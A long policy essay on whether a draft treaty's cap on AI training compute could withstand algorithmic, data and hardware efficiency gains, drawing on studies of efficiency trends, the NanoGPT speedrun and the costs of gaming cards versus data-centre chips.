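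But 10^18 FLOP is a tiny run. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored could finish it in about a minute. In two years they could reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training, and that is more compute than the run for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their 21,400-fold gain used. A group that ran a small hidden cluster for that long would therefore get most of the scale-dependent savings, but would miss those that appear only in still larger runs.

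The size of the effect is also poorly known. Epoch AI points out in its essay that the Transformer runs went no higher than 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17, so the figures for 10^23 lie five or six orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in the slope into a very large error in the total. In an appendix, Gundlach and colleagues start from a lower central estimate of 3,360-fold for 2023 and find that varying the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

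The direction of the effect is better supported. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which Transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs. Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek's, send each token through only a few of their parts. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this design cuts compute by a constant factor of 2, but two studies that Forethought cites find that the saving keeps growing with scale. One puts it at 7× for a training run of 10^22 FLOP, and the other at 20× for 10^20 FLOP.

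### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiments can't show what better text contributes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han measured this separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published model recipe and one public collection of training text. They then trained models on different pairings of recipe and text, such as an early recipe with recent text, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text.

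At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

The two kinds of gain hardly depended on each other, so it is reasonable to multiply them, which gives a total gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9× a year. A rate of 3× a year would have given more than 700-fold over the same period, and 10× a year a million-fold.

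Several features of the experiment lower its estimate. It covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the training that produces reasoning models. It uses public recipes, so it excludes companies' unpublished methods. Every recipe is a Transformer, so it misses what Gundlach and colleagues identify as the largest gain. The tests were also easy, and Erdil and Besiroglu's work on image models suggests that efficiency gains look smaller on easy tests than on hard ones.

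The balance between data and recipes may differ in large runs. Patel and Han think that careful selection helps small models most, because small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large model can absorb almost anything. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger, messier collection. Forethought cites a study in which filtering stopped helping once there was enough compute. Better recipes probably matter more in large runs than this experiment shows, because much of the research behind them aimed to keep large runs from breaking down or running out of memory, problems that hardly arise at 10^19 FLOP.

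So small developers may gain less than large ones from new designs and more from better data. That would help explain why Mertens and colleagues found a much larger fall in the compute needed when they included small developers, a result that is otherwise hard to reconcile with scale dependence. But small developers' best data often comes from a larger developer's model.

### Compute that the usual counts leave out

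DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the ability of BERT, the Google language model it was trained to imitate. According to Epoch AI's essay, training it took 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold on the usual accounting, which leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. If BERT took 100 units of compute, a developer who already has it needs only 3 more to make DistilBERT, but one starting from nothing needs 103.

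Synthetic data works in a similar way. A strong model writes new training text or rewrites existing text, and a smaller model learns from it. The usual counts of the smaller model's training compute omit both the compute used to train the strong model and the compute used to write the text. The writing alone can take more compute than the smaller model's entire training run. At two operations per active parameter for each token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, while training a model with 3 billion parameters on those tokens would take 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

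For a limit on training compute, the smaller figure is often the relevant one, because anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a legal limit can't undo the training that produced them. These savings depend on having a stronger model to act as the teacher, and people disagree about how long they can continue. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that they continue as long as the teachers improve. If a better teacher makes a better student of any given size, then a smaller student of the new teacher can match a larger student of the old one. A reader objected that distillation brings one large gain when developers first adopt it, after which small models only keep pace with large ones. Both positions imply that the gains would dwindle if the best teachers stopped improving.

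Distillation can't fully explain fast progress. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very high rates of progress, according to Epoch AI's essay.

### The 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tried to estimate how much each cause contributed to one well-documented drop in training cost. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, which cost about $43,000. By early 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, could use his program nanochat to train a model that matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The training took three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

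Byrnes suggests four factors that multiply to 600. Only some of them would help a developer to get round a compute limit.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Fewer operations in the run? | Shorter run on the same chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | No | No |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | Yes | Yes |
| Optimisation | 2.5× | No | Yes |
| Better data | 8× | Yes | Yes |

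The hardware figure is based on a trend of computing speed per dollar rising 30 percent a year. Optimisation here means engineering that makes a run faster and cheaper on a particular machine without reducing the number of operations, for instance by reducing the time its chips sit idle or by storing numbers with fewer digits.

Under a cap on training compute, only improvements in algorithms and data count, and together they give a 40-fold efficiency gain over seven years, or 1.7× a year. Under a cap on the number of chips, optimisation also counts, which raises the rate to 1.9× a year. Both rates are close to Patel and Han's result, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Byrnes was checking whether his view could fit the total and didn't measure the factors separately. Like Patel and Han, he was also explaining how to match a small, old model, which depends little on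 post-training.

He needed such a check because his view conflicts with what people in the industry report. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods were raising efficiency about 4× a year. Over seven years, that rate would produce a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds unbelievable for algorithms alone. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and they run at 40 percent of full speed, while its old cluster ran at 60 percent. If its engineers get the new cluster up to 60 percent, they may record a 1.5× gain in efficiency, although the company is using its chips no better than before. Multiplying that gain by the growth in the company's computing power would then count it twice. Other readers pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate and never said that it had held for seven years.

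Another reader argued that Byrnes underrates algorithms, citing a comparison between companies. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the score of two open model families from 2023 on a test of common sense, using about a tenth of their training compute and no distillation. Byrnes replied that data could also explain this. DeepMind had 2.1 terabytes of text from books, while the collection used for the other two had about a twentieth as much. Nobody has trained the same model on both collections to separate the two explanations.

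### How low could the requirement go?

Byrnes argues that each kind of engineering gain has a ceiling. Chips can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time, and no number can take up less than one bit. According to figures that a reader collected under his essay, large published training runs from 2019 to 2025 used between 30 and 55 percent of their chips' full speed, with no clear trend, which fits his argument. Meta's Llama 4 reached 39 percent in 2025, so even perfect use of the chips would make such a run only about 2.6 times as fast. A group with 16 hidden H100s therefore can't expect much from engineering gains, and these gains don't affect a cap on training compute at all.

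Learning algorithms have no ceiling as obvious as that. Byrnes estimates that they have contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He raised this from three- to fivefold in the first version of his essay after readers listed techniques that he and Gundlach and colleagues had left out, including a new optimiser that one reader valued at 2× by itself. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that their study deliberately stops in mid-2023. Byrnes's estimate isn't firm, since it doubled after a few days of comments, but the trend is slow even at the higher figure.

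Data might run out sooner. Patel and Han point out that there is no second internet to collect data from, and that developers can only improve a fixed collection so far by selecting from it. Synthetic data could get around this, but Patel and Han didn't test it. They say they have no particular reason to expect progress to stall.

These arguments all concern improvements to the current kind of model, which Byrnes doesn't expect to last. He thinks a different approach will eventually produce AI with general human abilities, without learning them from huge collections of human text, and that training it from scratch will take very little compute. If he is right, a compute limit that had held for years against gradual improvement could fail suddenly.

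The Transformer is a partial precedent for the kind of method Byrnes expects. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it improved efficiency far more than all the later refinements combined. But its advantage was largest in big training runs, while Byrnes expects a method that does well in small ones. Nobody has demonstrated such a method, and he admits that the history of language models is weak evidence about something so different.

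The best reason to think it possible is the human brain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods of estimation, including one based on the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and found a range from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. The central figure is about the speed of a single H100.

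A brain working at 10^15 FLOP per second would perform roughly 10^24 operations by the age of thirty (about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds), which is the MIRI draft's limit for a single training run. Across Carlsmith's range of estimates of the brain's speed, the total could be anywhere from 10^22, where the draft's monitoring begins, to 10^26.

This comparison doesn't set a minimum. Carlsmith stresses that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way, so the true requirement could be lower. It could also be much higher for anyone who doesn't know how the brain learns. His estimate assumes the right software, which he says may be very hard to create, and it sets aside limits on memory and on how fast a machine can move data. It also covers only running a brain-like system, and he warns that training one may take far more computation.

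The largest omission is evolution. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection shaped the structure and ways of learning that a newborn's brain already has. Ajeya Cotra used Carlsmith's work to forecast when AI might transform the economy. According to Epoch AI's guide to her report, her "lifetime anchor" is the computation one brain performs on the way to adulthood, and her "evolution anchor" is the computation performed since the first neurons appeared. Ahuja and Schmidt, who later re-examined the evolution anchor, describe it as an attempt to add up the computation done by all animals. It is many orders of magnitude larger than the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave only 5 percent of the weight in her forecast.

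Evolution was mostly a search for a good design, and developers can do that kind of search through many separate experiments, each far below a compute cap. Once somebody had found the design, only the part that corresponds to learning within a lifetime would have to fit in a single training run. If that run also had to repeat something like evolution, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would be very safe.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude before it meets a physical limit. This is better read as a guess about how much more a large amount of computing power could achieve with ideal software. It can't mean that every existing capability will take that much less compute to train, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would then shrink to 10^13, which is enough to train a 17-million-parameter model on one novel. A related estimate,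 discussed in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, came from asking people to guess how far efficiency could rise above the brain's level. The researcher who made it calls such limits "especially speculative".

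## Would the gains continue if large training runs were restricted?

Most of these rates come from a period when leading developers multiplied their training compute several times each year. Nobody has measured how fast methods improve when that growth stops. A strict cap like the one in the MIRI draft would force developers back to much smaller runs and keep them there, because the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit.

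### What a cap would take away

Some savings from better algorithms grow with scale, so the measured gains would be smaller if training compute stayed constant. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the company records an efficiency gain of about 3×. If it had instead used the 2026 methods with the old budget of 10^25 FLOP, the model would have been weaker, and the 2025 methods could have matched it with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of only 2.5×.

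Davidson thinks this correction is small in practice. He guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, before compute has grown much. But he is considering a case where compute stays level. If a cap were set far below the size of existing runs, developers would also lose some of the savings from methods they already have.

A second argument for a slowdown is that developers have to test ideas in large runs, because a method that helps a small model can fail in a big one. This matters less under a cap, because developers limited to, say, 10^24 FLOP would not need to know whether a method works at 10^26. The effect on distillation is more serious, because there would be no new, stronger models for smaller ones to learn from.

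Gains from post-training might last longer. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on Epoch AI's combined capability index rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. So about half the progress seems to have come from outside pretraining. Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply to the leading closed companies, or to a world where pretraining had stopped improving. Open-weight developers could also learn from increasingly strong closed models during the study period. The MIRI draft's limit on further training of existing models would restrict post-training too.

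### What past inventions cost to develop

If researchers need large amounts of compute to find better methods, a cap on compute would also somewhat slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI, a co-author of the draft treaty, tried to find out how much they need. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to add up the operations for every model its researchers had trained, and noted the combined speed of their chips.

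The last column below converts some of his figures into time on the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, using the draft's assumed pace.

| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the original experiments | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Compares the tokens in a passage directly | 4 × 10^19 | 42 minutes |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Makes those comparisons with less movement of data | 6.2 × 10^20 | 11 hours |
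| Grouped-query attention (2023) | Cuts the memory a model needs when it runs | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1.4 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balances model size against amount of text | 1.05 × 10^23 | 11 weeks |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10^23 | 9 months |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of training to develop. Nearly all of those do the same arithmetic faster, so their inventors already knew the results would not change and only had to time a few training steps.

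Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. If every research group had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 10^21 FLOP, about half would still have been possible. A limit of eight H100s gives about the same result. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The compute limits in the MIRI draft would have blocked even less. According to Barnett's table, none of the 36 innovations took as much as 10^24 FLOP, and 24 took less than 10^22, the level at which monitoring begins. Twenty-three of the papers report their hardware, and in 15 of those it was no faster than 16 H100s. The other eight innovations all fit very large models or long texts into the available memory, which matters less to people restricted to small runs.

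The Transformer was among the algorithmic advances that needed the least compute to develop. Its inventors used eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it later saved more compute than all the other advances combined, but nobody could have inferred that from the original experiments.

The research probably used more compute than Barnett estimated. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and Barnett didn't count the earlier research that each paper built on, or later work to confirm that a method works at scale. He also left out post-training and had no access to methods that companies keep secret. But these researchers had compute to spare, and with less they would probably have run smaller experiments and abandoned the bad ones sooner. Barnett thinks strong caps could push researchers towards methods that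 take little compute to develop and work best in small systems, which are the methods that would undermine a cap fastest.

Developing innovations is also getting more expensive. Among those that took a measurable amount of training, the operations used grew 2.5× a year (95 percent interval 1.9× to 3.4×), while the computing speed a dollar buys grew only about 1.3×. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s, and a strict cap would then start to hinder this work. I wouldn't rely on that extrapolation, though, because researchers with bigger budgets run bigger experiments whether or not they need to.

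Barnett also infers that American export controls on chips won't do much to slow algorithmic research in rival countries. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a similar case from DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed no better. But Llama was one of the two models that Shah had called inefficient. DeepSeek's run was also several times larger than the MIRI draft allows, so the comparison shows what a company can do when chips are scarce but not what would happen under a strict cap.

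### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that gives a closer look at research on very little hardware. Contestants use eight H100s to train a language model of about 124 million parameters, and the fastest to reach a set standard at predicting web text holds the record. METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 people set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that time the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

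Even at full speed, eight H100s perform less than 7 × 10^17 operations in 1.43 minutes, which is under a ten-thousandth of the amount at which monitoring would start under the MIRI draft. Renting them for that long at 2024 prices costs less than a dollar.

Most of the speed-up came from existing ideas. METR credits a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contestants took straight from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to existing ideas that they adapted, and only 1.6 to ideas that began in the contest. Early contestants were mostly catching up with frontier research, so their progress depended on work that other people had done, often with far more compute. Original inventions became more common as contestants ran out of techniques that were easy to copy. Only one of the first 20 records was an original invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The early exception was Muon, an optimiser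 that the developers of the very large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

A 31-fold gain in 22 months is more than 6× a year, but the contest began with a model much like GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Hans Gundlach, first author of the study of scale-dependent improvements, therefore spread the gain over seven years in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. He gets about 1.6× a year with the training text held fixed, and about 2.2× with a rough allowance for better data. Almost all of the gain came from using fewer operations, the kind of saving that would weaken a training cap.

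It is harder to know how much of this would transfer to larger models. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has warned that some of the innovations probably won't scale. Gundlach suspects that a few work only for one particular size of model, although he found only slightly smaller gains in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But a training run of 10^24 FLOP still uses more than a million times as much compute as a speedrun.

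These figures are close to the 1.9× a year that Patel and Han measured in small pretraining runs. If research under a cap progressed at that pace, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 2× a year instead of 3× to 20×. This is a rough guess. It could be too low because it leaves out post-training, or too high because it includes ideas that came from unrestricted frontier research.

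### The case for restricting research as well

Scher and colleagues defend the draft's ban on research partly on the grounds that better algorithms would steadily erode limits on compute. If algorithms became 3× more efficient each year, the size of cluster that inspectors need to watch would fall by two-thirds each year, until ordinary home computers were dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

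Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the Transformer alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at 3× a year. Gradual progress gives governments some warning that the limits are weakening, but a jump like that might not. A completely different approach to AI, like the one Byrnes expects, would be even worse.

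Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances general AI or makes the treaty harder to verify, but not research on specialised systems such as self-driving cars. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used only approved methods, perhaps from a fixed list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done banned research.

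Barnett's results support the argument for a ban but also suggest that the ban would be hard to enforce. Chip inspectors would find almost no trace of research that needs only eight chips, so enforcement would have to target the people doing it. There may be more of them than MIRI supposes. The speedrun's contestants worked from public code, and anyone who can rent eight H100s for a few minutes can try to compete. Inspectors would not see the methods used in runs below 10^22 FLOP. They might discover a secret method if someone tried to use it in a larger, monitored run, but not if it was used on a hidden cluster.

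Deciding which research to ban is also difficult. One of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue is a way of dividing up work inside a graphics chip. It came from research on high-performance computing in 2014, three years before the Transformer, and no ban on AI research would have covered it. Another is AdamW, an optimiser from a German university. A better optimiser can help train almost any neural network, including the specialised ones the treaty is supposed to spare.

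Restricting research would also harm science. Scher and colleagues concede that it is "normally a bad idea", and Barnett accepts that it would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks. The tools for tracking researchers could also serve an authoritarian government. MIRI's team replies that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons, and that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more than the restrictions would. The strength of that reply depends on how likely superintelligence is to be catastrophic, and someone who thinks the danger is remote has little reason to accept the restrictions.

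### Is AI speeding up the gains?

All of this assumes that people do the research. Existing models could still be used under a cap on training, and if they can do research, methods might improve faster than we would expect from past progress by human researchers.

Much of the recent argument about this is over the pretraining losses that Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. METR counts 13 models, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing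 groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These scores mean the models gave the right token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

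The chart plots loss against date, so it doesn't measure efficiency. Raschka remarks that he would still like to see loss plotted against training compute. The published curve can't show whether loss fell faster because OpenAI began much larger runs, in which case a cap would have prevented most of the acceleration, or because of better methods, in which case a cap might have made little difference.

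gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that no new acceleration in research is needed to explain the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then in roughly March 2026 came a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Several larger runs could have followed quickly, because the company had fixed its problems and had computing power waiting. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but thinks it is the explanation that others have to beat.

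The earlier part of the curve fits that story. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and such a long flat stretch makes the later fall look steep. The whole fall on METR's two lines averages about 0.05 a year over the four years, so the pace since February is only about three times that. The same newsletter also mentions possible measurement faults, including a small test sample and a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, though its author doubts that the bend is an illusion.

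Anthropic released its own curve on 4 December in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to Pachocki. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI's bend came mostly from clearing a backlog. However, the two companies used different text, so the curves can't be compared directly.

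Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching break in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, so test scores can rise while loss stays the same, and vice versa. Kaplan similarly says that reinforcement learning brought Anthropic large gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

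Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four capability measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the frontier as a whole is not improving at four times its old rate. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI, although many people credit its speedup to AI coding agents.

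The effect of AI on research is easier to see in researchers' work, though still hard to measure. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers there more than twice as productive. Methods don't necessarily improve twice as fast, because researchers also have to wait for experiments, and chips limit how many they can run. Many reports describe AI systems finding better algorithms, but METR warns that people mostly report the successes.

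Four of the speedrun's 77 records credit an AI agent, always alongside a person. METR judged all four improvements fairly shallow, though not noticeably shallower than recent human ones. One of the agents found that the program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR's own early tests of agents on the same task gave underwhelming results, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, which adds that the newest models could change that. The records go up only to March 2026, so they are weak evidence about the models now in use.

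What worries people most is a feedback loop in which better methods give better AI researchers, who then find still better methods. Davidson describes the usual test for this, which is a single number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If r is 1.5, doubling the research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^1.5, or 2.8. If that lets the same chips do 2.8 times as much AI research, the next round multiplies efficiency by 4.8, and progress accelerates with no new hardware. If r is 0.5, the successive gains are factors of 1.4 and 1.2, and progress slows toward a halt. Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Holding training compute fixed lowers r because scale-dependent gains shrink. Davidson and Epoch AI disagree mildly about how much this matters.

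A cap would still let such a loop run small experiments. Eight H100s could run about a thousand versions of the speedrun a day, not counting startup time. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone builds a model that can automate much of AI research. If Kwa is right, a treaty signed now would already be partly too late for that.

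## How quickly are small and consumer machines becoming powerful enough?

Hardware improves much more slowly than training methods. The computing speed a dollar buys grows roughly 1.3× to 1.5× a year, while central estimates for algorithmic efficiency range from 3× to 20× a year. If gaming cards follow the hardware trend, a card at the price of today's best one will take between 11 and 17 years to match the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Small clusters of data-centre chips are a more immediate problem because they can already do substantial training.

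### What a dollar buys

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, take the lower figure of 1.3× a year from an older Epoch AI estimate. Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher: after inflation, the average dollar bought 49 percent more speed each year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. It covers 24 models of AI chip sold from 2023 through 2025, and for each quarter it divides the combined speed of all the chips sold by what buyers paid for them.

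Three years is a short period, and most of the gain came after mid-2024, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Speed per dollar rose only 6 percent a year before then and roughly doubled each year afterward. But a longer comparison gives a similar overall rate. The GB300, which buyers first received in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast. That is a 37-fold improvement in speed per dollar over about nine years, or 1.49× a year. Nearly all of the improvement comes from new designs, because existing chips get cheaper much more slowly. The H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

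A chip's speed also depends on the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, though the shorter numbers are less precise. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits, so the H100 gets the same score in both formats. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training gets a one-time doubling in speed on the same chips, which this score doesn't count. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, major AI companies now widely train with 8-bit numbers. Chip designers have also added circuits for short formats. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit speed per chip rose 36 percent a year, and that new formats and specialised circuits brought additional gains.

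The MIRI draft's training limits count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore uses as much of the allowance as a 16-bit one, and a developer who switches to 8-bit training reaches 10^24 FLOP sooner.

Gaming cards, by contrast, have recently become more expensive. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, launched at $1,999 in January 2025, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. By September 2026 it cost at least $5,000 (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*), and in November the cheapest air-cooled versions cost at least three times the launch price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that graphics card prices in general rose 35 percent in three months. At launch, the RTX 5090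 gave about 2.8 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. At $6,000, it gives slightly less than the H100 did. The shortage may pass, but for now gaming cards are no longer a cheap way to assemble unmonitored computing power.

### A gaming card and a data-centre chip

NVIDIA's RTX 5090 graphics card has about a fifth of the H100's speed for ordinary 16-bit training. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists 209.5 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 419 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Both figures assume that the card keeps its running totals in 32 bits, as training usually requires to stop rounding errors from building up. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page gives a speed of 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, which is sixteen times the card's 16-bit speed and more than three times the H100's. That figure is for 4-bit numbers, which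 can take only 16 different values, and it assumes that the card can skip half of the work because the numbers involved are zero. Without the skipping, HMC Tech lists 1,676 trillion 4-bit operations per second.

The table compares the RTX 5090 with the GB300, using 4-bit speeds because Nvidia publishes those for both. The GB300's speed, memory and links come from slides by NVIDIA (2025). Its price is inferred from Epoch AI's figures.

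| | RTX 5090 | GB300 | GB300 compared with RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,676 | 15,000 | 9× |
| Memory | 32 GB | 288 GB | 9× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.79 TB per second | Up to 8 TB per second | 4.5× |
| Connection to other chips | About 128 GB per second, through the computer's ordinary expansion slot | 1,800 GB per second, within a group of 72 chips | 14× |
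| Price | $1,999 at launch, about $6,000 in November 2026 | About $42,000 | 21× at launch, 7× in November |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move numbers between its memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. If it is too low, those circuits sit idle. In proportion to its speed, the RTX 5090 gaming card has twice as much bandwidth as the GB300 and the same amount of memory. For a job that fits on one card, the RTX 5090 is much like a ninth of a GB300.

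Training becomes difficult when the model is too big for one card. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for every parameter: the parameter itself, the latest correction to it, and the optimiser's running averages. At that rate, a 32 GB gaming card can hold a model of at most 2 billion parameters, with no space left for intermediate results. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would need about 26,000 GB, or 800 such cards. Developers can reduce the memory needed by storing shorter numbers or recalculating some results, but not nearly enough to fit a model that size on one card.

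When developers split a model between chips, the chips have to exchange results at every step and wait for one another. The 72 GB300s in a rack have fast direct links, so they can work almost like one machine with 20,000 GB of memory. The RTX 5090 has no such link, according to Puget Systems' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB*, and an ordinary home computer usually has only one full-width expansion slot. The gap is wider for connections between computers. Nvidia's slides describe networking at 800 gigabits per second, while Scher and colleagues consider 25 gigabits per second faster than any internet connection outside a data centre.

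Gaming cards are limited by their speed when training small models, and by their small memory combined with the slow connections between them when training large ones. A group of gaming cards would therefore usually get less training done than a data-centre cluster with the same total speed.

### A year of training

The table shows how much training three machines could do in a year, assuming they run without interruption at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed and all the computation goes into one successful run. The largest machine, with 300 H100s, is an example of a cluster of a few hundred chips.

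| Machine | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10^22 | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 2.6 × 10^21 | 3.8 years | 380 years |
| 16 H100s | 2.0 × 10^23 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 300 H100s | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1 day | 14 weeks |

Scher and colleagues get two years for 16 H100s by assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent of peak speed, which together make the chips 2.5 times as fast.

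One gaming card could repeat the computation used to train GPT-2 in about four and a half months. For the smaller of Magic's two models, which predicted text about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the card would need 60 years and the 16 H100s less than ten months. The 300 H100s would need 2.6 years to match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself, or about a year at the draft's faster pace.

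The assumed 40 percent is within the range that developers have reported for large runs on data-centre chips. It is plausible for a single gaming card training a model that fits in its memory, but too optimistic for dozens of gaming cards connected by slow links. Assuming a single successful run is also optimistic, because part of a real project's time goes to failed attempts and small experiments.

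Gaming cards also use more electricity for the same amount of computation. The price trends in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) cover only purchase prices, not electricity, cooling or infrastructure. An RTX 5090 draws 575 watts and an H100 about 700, but the H100 does nearly four times as much 16-bit arithmetic for the same electricity. Matching 16 H100s would take 75 RTX 5090s, which would draw 43 kilowatts instead of 11.

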